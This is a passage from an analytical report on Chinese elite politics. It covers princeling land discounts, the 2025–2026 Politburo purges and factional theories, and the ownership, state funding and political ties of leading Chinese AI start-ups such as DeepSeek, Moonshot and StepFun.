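The discount ranged from 55.4 to 59.9 per cent across the main comparisons. Firms with ties to the Standing Committee received a further discount of 17 to 20 per cent, according to a summary in the South China Morning Post. The officials seemed to benefit too, as provincial Party secretaries who gave these discounts were 23.4 per cent more likely to rise to national leadership.

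If that is right, a provincial secretary could use public land to win support for his promotion without taking a bribe. But a secretary who already had friends in the Politburo might have been more likely both to sell land to their relatives and to get promoted, which could also explain the promotion result.

The data also have serious flaws. *Are Princelings Truly Busted?* (Manso 2025) found that 388,903 of the 1,208,621 rows were exact copies of other rows apart from the transaction number. About half of the princeling purchases were copies. Some reflected the sale of identical neighbouring plots, but many recorded the same sale more than once.

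After Manso removed all the copies, the discount in the 500-metre comparison fell only from 57.0 to 55.3 per cent. She couldn't recalculate the promotion results, because the published data didn't link each sale to an official. So the evidence for the discount is strong, but the figure of 23.4 per cent needs more caution.

Manso also found that Chen and Kung had misread their own measure of land area. They reported that princeling firms bought slightly more land than others, about 0.2 per cent more a year in one comparison. But their code had divided the area by a million instead of taking its logarithm, so that difference was actually about 2,000 square metres a year, or 7.5 per cent of what a typical buyer purchased.

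Manso's 2026 paper describes how officials can arrange a low price for land at a supposedly public auction. In a two-stage sale known as a listing (unrelated to stock markets), local officials check each bidder's qualifications. They can reject a rival or delay its approval until the first stage, which often lasts only ten working days, has begun. If only one active bidder is left at the end of that stage, it gets the land at its own price. Ma Jian did something similar for Guo in the Minzu takeover, helping mainly by keeping other bidders away.

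Xi's anti-corruption campaign seems to have reduced the discounts without ending them. With the copies removed, princeling firms in the 500-metre comparison got discounts of about 60 per cent before the campaign and about 46 per cent afterwards. Using new data, Manso found that average land prices rose by 6.78 per cent in places and months with corruption indictments. This measure covers all buyers, not only princeling firms, but it also suggests that officials sold land more honestly when they feared investigation.

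The study covers land rather than technology. Local governments did politically connected firms a favour by selling them cheap land, whereas at Ant the company did the favour, by giving connected investors a chance to buy valuable shares. The study counted the families of Politburo members in general, so the discounts did not go only to Xi's rivals. A provincial secretary who wanted promotion had a reason to please any Politburo member.

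### The Party's own warnings about power and capital

Party leaders describe alliances between officials and businesspeople as a political danger as well as a form of theft. In January 2018 the CCDI told its investigators to focus on cases where political and economic problems were intertwined and "interest groups" had formed. Zhuang Deshui, a Peking University specialist, said in the South China Morning Post's *China's graft-busters told to zero in on political loyalty and discipline* that the Party sees such groups as a greater threat than bribe-taking because they aim at "seizing state power".

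In a statement in January 2022, the day after the broadcast about Zhou Jiangyong, the CCDI promised to "cut the link between power and capital" and to investigate corruption behind platform monopolies, meaning the dominance of large internet companies. Bishop (2022), in *Corruption investigators coming for platform monopolies?*, listed this language among the changes from the previous year's statement.

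After a Central Committee meeting in July 2024, Zhang Fuhai, a senior CCDI official, went further in *Eradicate the Breeding Ground and Conditions for Corruption*, calling the punishment of collusion between government and business a top priority. The Chinese phrase, 重中之重, is stronger, meaning roughly "the most important of the important things". Cao (2025) reported in *China's battle against corruption seen as unceasing endeavor* that the CCDI's January 2025 statement again addressed cases that mix politics and economics.

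The January 2026 statement is the clearest about what each side gets. The Chinese text in Hunan Daily (2026) lists three problems: collusion between government and business (政商勾连), "power providing protection for capital" (权力为资本提供保护) and "capital penetrating into the political field" (资本向政治领域渗透). The translations follow Tracking People's Daily's *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection*.

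The translation is accurate. The verb in the last phrase, 渗透, can also mean "seep" or "infiltrate", so it suggests a gradual and hidden process. The wording covers both officials who shield a company and a company that gains influence over officials.

The same passage tells investigators to look for agreed proxy shareholding, in which one person holds shares on behalf of another. That would be more serious than the layers between Boyu and Ant. Public records could reveal those layers, but a private agreement may not appear in any register, so an official could own part of a company without his name or a relative's being recorded.

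Elsewhere the statement condemns 宗派主义, translated as "factionalism", which can also mean sectarianism. It doesn't say that companies are financing factions, and the two warnings are in separate parts of the text. Official warnings of this kind give the leadership a reason to purge people it distrusts, so they are better evidence of what the Party fears than of how often what it fears happens. The sectors the CCDI singled out for 2026 include finance, energy and state-owned enterprises, but not AI or internet companies.

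## The purges of 2025 and 2026, and whether factions still exist under Xi

Bo Xilai and Zhou Yongkang had risen under earlier leaders, so Xi Jinping owed them little. The Politburo that took office in October 2022 was his own choice. He had led the Party for ten years by then and could presumably exclude anyone he distrusted. Even so, four of its 24 members have fallen since 2025.

Xi's followers may have formed factions of their own, or he may have removed these four for other reasons. Which explanation is right affects what an AI company could gain from a patron.

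### The four Politburo members

| Member | Post | What the authorities announced | Stated charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission | Expulsion, 17 October 2025 | Serious breaches of Party discipline and suspected duty-related crimes involving very large sums |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission | Investigation, January 2026; expulsion, 21 September | Forming cliques, disloyalty, taking bribes for promotions |
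| Ma Xingrui | Former Party secretary of Xinjiang | Investigation, April 2026; expulsion, 14 July | Taking bribes, trading favours for sex and money, letting relatives profit from his position |
| Chen Jining | Party secretary of Shanghai | Investigation, 24 November 2026 | "Suspected severe violations of discipline and laws" |

Zhang was China's most senior general and a close ally of Xi, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). The Party expelled him and Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of the Joint Staff Department, at the same time. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that investigators found the two had "formed self-serving cliques" and had taken a huge sum in bribes from people they helped to promote. The report gives no details of the cliques' membership or purpose.

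Ma's case looks more like the corruption cases of earlier years. Xinhua's *Ma Xingrui expelled from CPC, public office* (2026) lists favours in "business operations, project contracting and job promotion", and homes his relatives bought below market price. It doesn't name a company or mention a clique.

The authorities have disclosed even less about Chen. Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) gives only the stock phrase in the table. Chen had been president of Tsinghua University, environment minister and mayor of Beijing, according to Lin's *Shanghai Party Chief Chen Jining Under Investigation* (2026). "We have no idea what got him in trouble," Bishop wrote in *Another Politburo member goes down* (2026). For a couple of weeks, the main rumour had been that the CCDI was about to investigate a different Politburo member, the Party secretary of Chongqing.

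### The army command and the October plenum

The Central Military Commission, which commands the army, had seven members in 2022. The Party expelled one of them, the former defence minister Li Shangfu, in 2024, and two more, the generals He Weidong and Miao Hua, in 2025. Zhang and Liu lost their seats on 28 August 2026, leaving two active members, including Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

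The other is Zhang Shengmin, a general prominent in the anti-corruption campaign. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that he joined the Politburo in October. At lower levels, newly promoted generals have taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers seem to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

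The gaps were also visible at the October plenum, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that 162 full members and 117 alternates attended. That is 279 of the 376 people elected to the committee in 2022. *中共五中全會出席率創歷史最低！33高官遭開除黨籍 「他」終於現身閉幕式* (黃, 2026) reports that 315 had attended a year earlier, and cites the Hong Kong outlet HK01's calculation that the 2026 attendance rate was the lowest since 1978.

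The total of 376 includes people the Party had already removed. *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), a summary by the Indian news agency IANS of an article in The Diplomat, lists 37 full members and 15 alternates removed since 2022. That leaves 324 people, about 45 of whom didn't attend. Nearly 20 of the absentees were full members, including the commander of the navy, but only three of those full members were formally under investigation. The number in political trouble may therefore be higher than the official announcements suggest, but some absentees may have been ill or dead, so absence alone doesn't show that a particular member is in trouble.

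The plenum confirmed 33 expulsions, a record according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026). Several of those expelled had held power over companies. Jin Zhuanglong had been minister of industry and information technology. Yi Huiman had run the securities regulator when it approved Ant's listing in 2020, although no public information connects his case to Ant. The head of the financial regulator, Li Yunze, lost his Party posts but was not expelled.

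A company that had cultivated these ministries and regulators over the past few years would have lost several useful contacts at once.

### Why the 2027 congress raises the stakes

Every five years the Party holds a congress that chooses a new Central Committee, which then formally elects the Politburo, its Standing Committee and the general secretary. In practice, the leaders decide the important appointments beforehand. The next congress is due in autumn 2027, so officials removed before then lose their chance of promotion, and others can take their seats.

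Political watchers had seen Chen as a good candidate for the Standing Committee, according to The Straits Times' *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026). Top posts in Shanghai have often led to higher office. Xi briefly ran the city in 2007, after an investigation brought down its Party secretary, Chen Liangyu.

The timing fits an older pattern, in which a Politburo member who ran a large city was removed or investigated before a party congress. Chen Liangyu was dismissed as Shanghai's party chief in September 2006, about a year before the 2007 congress. Bo Xilai was removed as Chongqing's party chief eight months before the 2012 congress. Sun Zhengcai, who took over Chongqing that November, came under investigation about three months before the 2017 congress. There was no such case before the 2022 congress.

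This might be because leaders remove rivals while there is still time to affect the new line-up. But the Party also vets candidates more closely before a congress, and closer vetting would turn up more corruption.

Xi's own position is also at stake. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again*, expect him to take a fourth term as general secretary, lasting until 2032, when he will be 79. They think Chen's fall may be connected to the congress, but say they don't know why he fell. Joseph Torigian, a historian of Chinese elite politics, told NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026) that Xi was preparing for the congress by "ensuring that everybody is on the same page as him".

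### The argument that Xi has destroyed the factions

No unit, province or ministry is known to have resisted any of these removals. Shanghai's leaders met late on the night of the announcement about Chen and pledged "absolute loyalty to the party". The army's top general, a Politburo member, was also removed without public resistance. If someone in his position could not save himself, it is hard to see what use a faction still has.

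The groups that commentators used to describe have also lost their senior figures. One was made up of Jiang Zemin's associates from Shanghai, and another of officials who, like Hu Jintao, had risen through the Communist Youth League. Hu Chunhua, a Youth League official once tipped as a future leader, is now a vice-chairman of the national advisory body.

Victor Shih's *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) offers an explanation for how a leader gets into this position. Shih uses biographical data on senior officials and historical documents to study how Mao Zedong protected himself in his last decade. Mao promoted people who couldn't easily replace him. Some were veterans who were politically tainted because they had once served under one of his rivals. Others were radical writers with few friends in the army or the bureaucracy.

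Shih argues that the veterans who ran China after Mao also preferred weak successors, which eventually left Xi with few strong competitors. Organised opposition may therefore be absent more because few people were in a position to oppose Xi than because officials are loyal. Shih's book came out before the recent purges, but they could fit his argument, because an acting commander with no following of his own is less of a threat than Zhang Youxia.

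Xi doesn't seem to think he has won his officials' loyalty. The Week's *Empty seats in the Great Hall* (2026) describes a speech in which he attacked "performative obedience" and officials who "stand ready to jump ship at any moment". It also quotes the Singaporean commentator Han Yong Hong, who writes that Xi "has still struggled to secure genuine loyalty" despite the concentration of power at the top.

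Zhang's case complicates the claim that factions no longer exist under Xi. If the charge against him is true, the second most powerful man in the army built a clique under Xi, even though the two had worked together for years. If it is false, the Party is willing to invent such charges, so its statements are poor evidence about factions in general. Either way, there is much stronger evidence that the centre can remove officials than that it can choose loyal ones.

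### Networks among Xi's own followers

Another view is that after Xi beat his rivals, his own followers split into groups. Tatlow and Feng describe Chen as part of a political network from Tsinghua University, which has supplied officials to the Party-state for years. They name Chen Xi as the network's leader. He is a former Party secretary of the university who later headed the Organisation Department, the Party body that handles senior appointments.

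Chen Xi retired in the summer of 2026. He was old enough to retire, but there were also questions about whether he was politically safe. Tatlow and Feng suggest that Chen Jining may have lost his powerful backer, or *kaoshan* (literally "a mountain to lean on").

The two careers fit this account reasonably well. Chen Xi ran the Organisation Department from 2017 to 2023, and Chen Jining became Shanghai party secretary and joined the Politburo in October 2022. The head of that department can propose candidates and block others, which is among the most valuable things a patron can do.

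But Xi has the final say on posts that senior, and he also has ties to Tsinghua. He received his doctorate there, knew Chen Xi well and promoted Chen Jining himself. Chen Jining could therefore be a client of either Chen Xi or Xi. Under Nathan's definition, a faction needs an exchange of protection for loyalty or services, and having worked at the same university doesn't establish that such an exchange took place.

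Zhang is accused of taking bribes for promotions, which is closer to an exchange of that kind. But an officer who has paid for his post may feel he owes his general nothing more. He still has a reason to keep the bribe secret, since exposure would ruin them both.

What happens next could help show which explanation is right. If the centre is breaking up a Tsinghua network, other officials from the university should lose their posts over the coming months, including some who never worked with Chen in Beijing or Shanghai. If the case is mainly about bribery, his relatives and business contacts are more likely to be in trouble. The reported review of technology investments that Chen supported fits a corruption case slightly better, but regulators might also review his projects after his fall to protect themselves.

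### The case against seeing factions everywhere

Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, questioned factional analysis of the leadership in *The Trouble with Factions* (2015), an article in the Hoover Institution's *China Leadership Monitor*. She accepted that the approach had explained a good deal about leadership conflicts in some earlier periods, but doubted that it was as useful for the two decades before she wrote.

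Factions are hard to identify partly because outsiders usually can't see loyalty or favours. They instead infer membership from biographical ties, such as a shared home province, employer or university. A senior official has many of these. Chen Jining, for example, could be placed in a Tsinghua, Beijing or environment ministry group, or counted as a protégé of Xi. An analyst who picks the label after a purge can therefore make almost any official's fall look factional.

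The rumours of autumn 2026 show how poor outsiders' information is. After Hu Chunhua missed a ceremony in October, speculation spread that he had vanished and would miss the plenum, but state television then showed him at its closing session. Before Chen's fall, the rumours were about a different Politburo member.

There are also simpler explanations for these four cases. Tatlow and Feng argue that corruption is so common in the Party that the charge against Chen may well be true, whatever the reason for investigating him. They cite a Chinese political scientist, Mao Shoulong, who suggested that Chen was perhaps too well qualified. Chen had spent a decade in Britain and was one of the few officials of his rank with a foreign doctorate. Xi may simply have stopped trusting him.

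Still, Miller's objection is a stronger argument against naming the factions than against the existence of patronage. In the Zhou Yongkang case, the patron was known, his clients owed him their careers, and courts made findings about what they did for each other. Zhou retired only three years before her article appeared.

### What promotion records show

Statistics can help test whether faction labels mean anything, because meaningless labels wouldn't predict promotions. *Factions in Nondemocracies*, a 2023 *Econometrica* paper by the economists Patrick Francois, Francesco Trebbi and Kairong Xiao, uses a database of officials' careers from the end of the Deng Xiaoping era into Xi's presidency. The economists assigned officials to factions based on their biographies, then looked at who got which posts.

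They found that people from the top leader's faction had an advantage in promotion, and that the leading posts within a political unit tended to go to people from different factions.

A made-up example shows why the mixing is informative. Suppose one faction holds 30 per cent of all senior posts, and the centre ignores factions when choosing a province's Party secretary and governor. The faction would then get both jobs in about 9 per cent of provinces (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). If it gets both in only 3 per cent, somebody is probably keeping its members apart.

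In the economists' model of these patterns, members of a faction benefit from a strong leader but compete with each other for the same limited number of posts. An official may therefore do better in a province where his superior belongs to another group. A faction in this model is a loose alliance of ambitious people, which could explain why so few of Chen's supposed allies have said or done anything to help him.

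This is decent evidence that factional ties affected careers across the whole period, and it weakens the claim that outsiders imagine them. It doesn't fully answer Miller, because the labels still come from biographies and could partly reflect experience or training. The results also rely on years when Jiang's and Hu's followers shared power. When nearly every leader owes his post to Xi, researchers have much less variation to work with, and the finer divisions among his followers may not appear in official biographies.

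Personal networks probably still matter a good deal for promotion under Xi, but nothing public suggests that any of them could resist him. It is not known whether Chen fell because he belonged to such a network.

### What a company could get from a patron

If Xi has destroyed the factions, no official below him can protect a company from the centre for long. It would then make sense for an AI company to deal directly with central bodies, spread its contacts widely and avoid owing anything to one person, although Ant's wide contacts did not prevent Xi from stopping its listing.

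If Xi's followers compete through networks, a patron is more useful to an AI company. He could help with a licence, a state contract or a rival's investigation, as long as Xi doesn't object. The company would be supporting one group of Xi's followers against another, though it might believe it was loyal to the centre.

If outsiders are mostly imagining factions, a company would find individual officials willing to take a bribe but no organised group to join. It could still get into trouble for factional activity, because the Party decides afterwards what counts as a clique.

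The purges have made any patron less reliable. Both generals on the 2022 Politburo and two of its 21 civilians other than Xi fell in a little under two years. At that rate, about one in four of those civilians would fall within five years. Two cases are far too few for a forecast, but a founder could reasonably expect to outlast his protector. Investigators would then want to know what the protector had done for him.

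Some companies might accept that risk. Ma Jian and Sun Lijun both lasted well over a decade, and a firm that needs one approval this year may not care who is in office in 2031. A company expecting to reach decisive AI soon would have an even shorter horizon.

Officials' incentives are harder to predict. A frightened official has more reason to want money abroad, early warning of an investigation, or damaging information about his rivals, and a technology company might supply all of these. IANS's *Empty seats cast shadow over Chinese Communist Party's plenum* (2026) cites an opinion from The Diplomat that the purges have made Xi many enemies and that he may face a challenge. The IANS article offers no evidence that anyone is organising one.

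Fear also makes officials avoid each other. Tatlow and Feng describe a satirical video in which Chen arrives at a prison for senior officials and finds two inmates playing chess. One asks whom he got too close to, and the other asks whom he wasn't close enough to. An official who can't tell which mistake is more dangerous may do nothing.

Neil Thomas, a specialist at the Asia Society, told NPR that local officials may become more passive and experiment less to avoid attracting the discipline inspectors' attention. Inspectors will also report to the central authorities more regularly, which should make local protection harder to hide.

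Most officials would probably avoid an alliance with an AI company because it would leave witnesses and records. An official who already expects to be purged has little left to lose and may take the risk. More officials may come to expect a purge, because even Xi's allies are purged without warning.

### What a succession would change

Few observers expect Xi to name a successor in 2027, according to NPR. Open calls for him to step down come mainly from abroad. In November 2026, Xue Jian, a Chinese entrepreneur living in Tokyo, published a letter asking Xi to give up a fourth term and let a committee replace him.

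If Xi named an heir, officials would have a second person to follow. Companies would have a reason to befriend the heir long before he could do anything for them, perhaps by letting his relatives buy shares. Xi would then have to worry about loyalty to a rival, which may be one reason he hasn't chosen anyone.

Xi has no heir, so the danger would come if he died or became too ill to rule. The heads of the CCDI, the police and the army all hold their posts because of him, and no one else has clear authority over them. Without Xi, the military commission would have only one general left. In a succession struggle, an AI company might receive contradictory orders from two bodies that are both legally entitled to give them, and each might promise to protect it from the other.

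The aftermath of Mao's death on 9 September 1976 shows how fast such a struggle can end. The radicals he had promoted, including his wife, controlled much of the press but had little support in the army. On 6 October, 27 days after Mao died, his successor, Hua Guofeng, had them arrested with the help of a veteran marshal and Wang Dongxing, who commanded the leaders' guard unit. The arrests required only a fairly small armed force in the right place.

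In a struggle that short, money and company shares would be of limited use, because buying support takes time. Information about where rivals were and whom they were calling could help immediately, but only if the company already had a working system for collecting it and an insider willing to use that system on China's leaders.

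## Who owns, funds and hosts China's leading AI companies

A faction that wanted an AI company's help in a short succession struggle would need influence over the company before the struggle began. That influence could come from owning shares, from a local government that provides land, computing power or subsidies, or from the police or the army as important customers. An official might also know the founders personally, for example through a university.

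The start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu are good places to look for such holds because their ownership is still changing. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by WireScreen, a firm that analyses Chinese corporate records, traces their shareholders as of 6 August 2026.

| Company | Base and founding year | Founders' position | Government bodies' stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou, 2023 | Liang Wenfeng holds 81.6% | 0.28% |
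| Moonshot | Beijing, 2023 | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% | 18.1% |
| StepFun | Shanghai, 2023 | No current figure | State-backed, percentage unknown |
| MiniMax | Shanghai, 2021 | Yan Junjie holds 22.7% of shares, but controls the company through extra voting rights | No figure |
| Zhipu | Beijing, 2019 | Eight shareholders acting together hold 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University |

The figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot cover only each firm's Chinese operating company. Many Chinese start-ups also have a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands. Venture investors hold their shares in that company, which files nothing in China.

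### How look-through ownership works

Most of WireScreen's percentages are look-through figures, which it calculates by tracing each shareholder back to its own owners and multiplying the stakes along the way. If a city government owned 40 per cent of a fund that owned 10 per cent of an AI company, the city would have a look-through stake of 4 per cent, although the company's register would list only the fund.

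Moonshot had 13 direct shareholders in August, none of them a government body. WireScreen found that 18 government bodies held a combined 18.1 per cent indirectly through these shareholders. The national pension fund had the most, at 7.4 per cent. Shenzhen's finance bureau had 2.7 per cent, the central state-assets commission 1.3 per cent, and the city of Yangzhou 1 per cent. Most of the others had well under 1 per cent each.

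This could have happened without anyone hiding anything, because Chinese state bodies often invest through funds. In July 2026, for example, the news site Bianews reported that Moonshot's new shareholders included a fund whose name began with the Chinese words for "social security fund".

Stakes like these give officials an interest in Moonshot's success but little power over the company. A fund's manager normally votes the fund's shares, and Yang held a majority anyway. The 18 bodies answer to different superiors, so Shenzhen's Party secretary can't direct shares bought with Yangzhou's money. Still, a fund manager who owed his job to that secretary might relay the secretary's request to Yang, who would have to guess how seriously to take it.

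Yang may have lost his majority since then. Moonshot's registered capital rose by about 47 per cent in a change reported on 14 August, according to 钛媒体's *月之暗面增资至224万元，增幅约47%*. If other shareholders took the whole increase, his 51.8 per cent stake would have fallen to about 35 per cent (51.8 ÷ 1.47).

That is plausible, because Moonshot had to unwind its overseas holding company before it applied to list in Hong Kong, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Investors who held shares abroad would probably have become registered shareholders of the Chinese company. But a company can also raise its registered capital by converting reserves, which needn't change anyone's percentage stake. That might explain a second, much larger increase of 417 per cent, reported in 财闻's *月之暗面增资 增幅达417.09%* (2026).

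### Shanghai's money in StepFun

Shanghai's government has invested in StepFun, but the size of the stake it got is unclear. 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026) lists Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment among the backers of a December 2024 funding round. WireScreen reports that Shanghai state investment vehicles, Pudong Venture Capital and the state insurer China Life joined another round in January 2026. In May, 鉅亨網 reported that Hong Kong's government investment company was also investing.

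In WireScreen's last register for StepFun, the founder's holding is 99 per cent. That figure is now close to useless because it predates April 2026, when StepFun dismantled its offshore structure and became a joint-stock company.

Of the five companies, StepFun is probably the easiest for a single city's leaders to gain leverage over. Several of its state investors answer to the Shanghai government, whereas Moonshot's government money comes from many places.

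### DeepSeek after its second funding round

Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek from his own hedge fund until 2026. He has since given up part of his stake but kept control. In its second funding round, DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (15.8 billion dollars), and its registered capital rose by about 21 per cent in November. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts Liang's direct and indirect stake at about 67.4 per cent. This matches his August stake of 81.6 per cent, which a 21 per cent increase in capital would dilute to about 67.4 per cent.

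Nearly all of DeepSeek's outside investors own part of a partnership rather than shares in the company itself. The second-round partnership holds 17.27 per cent of DeepSeek and the first-round partnership holds 7.04 per cent, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). Liang owns 99 per cent of the company that manages the second-round partnership. Investors in either partnership have no votes, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026).

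The exception is a national AI fund, which owns its shares directly. In August its 0.28 per cent stake was reportedly the only outside holding with voting rights, and it now has 0.39 per cent. That is too small to block anything Liang wants, but a direct shareholder can usually ask to see some company records.

The state's total stake in DeepSeek has grown much more than the fund's. State investors supplied 27 per cent of the money in the second round, up from 2 per cent in the first, according to 智东西's summary of a report by The Information. That works out at roughly 5 per cent of the company.

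China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life were among these investors. They are national companies, so a provincial leader has no authority over them. But national ownership doesn't guarantee that the centre directs a company's money, since Zhou Yongkang's followers ran CNPC, which was also a national company.

Boyu Capital, which was co-founded by Jiang Zemin's grandson and had a stake in Ant, invested 3.5 billion yuan in DeepSeek. Its fund holds 3.35 per cent of the second-round partnership, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, which gives Boyu an indirect stake in DeepSeek of about 0.58 per cent (0.0335 × 0.1727). There is no sign that Boyu has any influence over DeepSeek. But Ant's owners came under investigation shortly before Ant was due to list, and DeepSeek hopes to list in Shanghai in 2027, according to 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026).

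DeepSeek has also turned investors away. 动察Beating describes a state-backed fund that wanted to invest 3 billion yuan. The fund approached an executive at Liang's hedge fund through an intermediary, got a company email address and heard nothing more. 杨 reports that DeepSeek vetted the names of would-be investors and left almost no room to negotiate terms. One state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow the partnership structure.

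The officials behind these funds either couldn't force their way in or didn't think it was worth a fight. Either way, a state-backed investor can't count on getting what it asks for.

### Land, electricity and subsidies

Local governments can help AI companies without owning them. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes how provinces and cities used subsidies to compete for AI companies after 2017. For example, an Ant affiliate bought land in Hangzhou at a discount in 2019.

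For AI developers, sites and electricity for data centres may be worth more than office land. DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to 动察Beating. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, so the project will need a lot of cooperation from whoever controls land and grid connections there. Officials could ask for something in return, though the plan isn't evidence that any have.

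Competition between cities protects a company from local officials' demands only until it has built something it can't move. If Shanghai's officials asked too much of StepFun, it could in principle move its staff to another city, but DeepSeek couldn't move a data centre.

### Government and military customers

Zhipu specialises in private systems for government bodies and businesses, according to a June 2026 column by Guo Tian for DoNews. Such systems typically run on the customer's own computers, so a police chief who had one could use it to study his rivals without Zhipu's knowledge. Similarly, Hikvision needn't have known whom the Chongqing police were watching through its cameras.

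Yin Qi, StepFun's chairman since January 2026, co-founded Megvii, a facial recognition company that the United States has put on restriction lists because of its surveillance work. He may know people in the police from his time at Megvii, but that doesn't show that StepFun sells to the police.

The evidence on military customers is more indirect. WireScreen notes that the US Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. The listing is a foreign government's judgement, and it doesn't identify a Chinese officer who could call on the companies for help.

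A customer's influence over a company depends on how easily the company could replace the contract. A developer that earned most of its money from one ministry would find it hard to refuse that ministry a favour, while losing a single police bureau's contract would do little harm to a developer with thousands of business customers.

### University ties

Zhipu grew out of the computer science department at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which still owns 3.5 per cent of it. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, used to teach at Tsinghua. Tsinghua professors also sit on the government's AI advisory bodies, so a founder with a Tsinghua background may be able to directly contact someone who advises ministers.

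But a shared background is weak evidence of loyalty. WireScreen drew on the news site The Wire China's February 2025 list of 52 leading people in Chinese AI. Five of them worked at Tsinghua at the time. Sixteen had worked at Microsoft at some point, most of them at its Beijing research laboratory, though Microsoft has no known faction in Chinese politics.

Only seven of the 52 were Communist Party members, and one of those seven was a chief executive. Most founders therefore have no Party career for a patron to advance, so a patron would have to offer them something else.

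### Who makes national AI policy

Several national bodies share responsibility for AI, and the lead has passed between them. In Singer and Sheehan's account, the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated policy from 2017 to early 2020. The Cyberspace Administration then became dominant during the crackdown on technology companies. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the leadership wanted growth and feared China was falling behind, so it gave the National Development and Reform Commission a bigger role.

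The companies have had some success bargaining with these bodies. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have required AI developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Scholars proposed changes, and Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final rules, published that July, were softer. As far as is known, this was ordinary lobbying that didn't require a patron.

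Xi has the final say. The Wire China's list includes four policymakers: Ding Xuexiang, Yin Hejun, Lin Xin and Wu Zhaohui. Ding, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, is by far the most senior. Yin was the science minister when the list came out.

Because the lead has shifted between ministries, a company that wants an ally in government has reason not to rely on just one. A contact at the science ministry would have been very useful in 2018 but much less so by 2021.

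### Chen Jining and the AI companies

Before his fall, Chen Jining led Tsinghua University, Beijing's city government and Shanghai's Party committee. Four of the five companies have roots in those places. Zhipu came out of Tsinghua, Moonshot is in Beijing, and StepFun and MiniMax are in Shanghai.

These overlaps are not evidence of an alliance, because Beijing and Shanghai are two of the main centres of China's AI industry and anyone who had governed both would have similar ones.

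The dates don't suggest much of a pattern either. Chen left Tsinghua years before any of the five companies existed. MiniMax was already in Shanghai when he took over there in October 2022, and Moonshot started in Beijing after he had left the city. Only Zhipu and StepFun began in a city while he held one of its top posts.

The one credible report linking Chen to AI companies is the Reuters story about the suspended listings of StepFun and Infinigence, which supplies computing power to AI developers. The story relies on two unnamed people and describes Chen as the official who had championed both companies, according to Faisal (2026), in *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans*. Shanghai state investors back both companies, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

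A city leader who promotes local technology companies is doing a normal part of his job. Calling StepFun his client would also require evidence that the company gave him something in return, such as money, data or a job for a relative, and no such evidence is public. The listings may have been suspended simply because it would be awkward to sell shares to the public before regulators finish reviewing Chen's projects.

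### How far the companies are from decisive AI

The best Chinese models are good but not ahead of the best American ones. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 and said it outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Moonshot was preparing to list its shares at the time, so it had a reason to praise its own model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

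In August ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said that foreign competitors had pulled ahead of it in language models, according to 财新网's *T早报｜宇树科技今日开启申购* (2026). This is fairly credible, because companies rarely volunteer that they are behind. China's best models are probably some months behind the American ones.

In a struggle inside China, though, the gap between Chinese models would matter more, because the other side would probably use Chinese models too. That gap looks small. Guo's column describes models from Zhipu, Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi each attracting attention in turn over the previous year. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei also have advanced models, and far more money than most start-ups.

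Investors don't seem to expect one start-up to leave the others behind. In September 2026 Moonshot was worth about $50 billion, Zhipu $66 billion and DeepSeek $74 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's second funding round later raised its valuation to about $92 billion. Valuations are a crude measure of technology because they also reflect expected sales. But if investors knew that a company was on the verge of decisive AI, it would presumably be worth many times more than its rivals.

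A lead would also be hard to keep, because researchers who change jobs take what they know with them. By April 2026, ten of the nearly 300 authors of DeepSeek's latest technical report had left the company. 动察Beating reports that one core researcher went to Tencent and another reportedly joined ByteDance. Moonshot gives away even more by publishing K3's weights.

A patron who won over DeepSeek would still depend on Huawei for chips, or on whoever decides which customers get them. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for its planned data centre, but Huawei could initially supply only about 16,000. DeepSeek also buys Nvidia chips, but these have become much more expensive in China.

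### What one patron could capture

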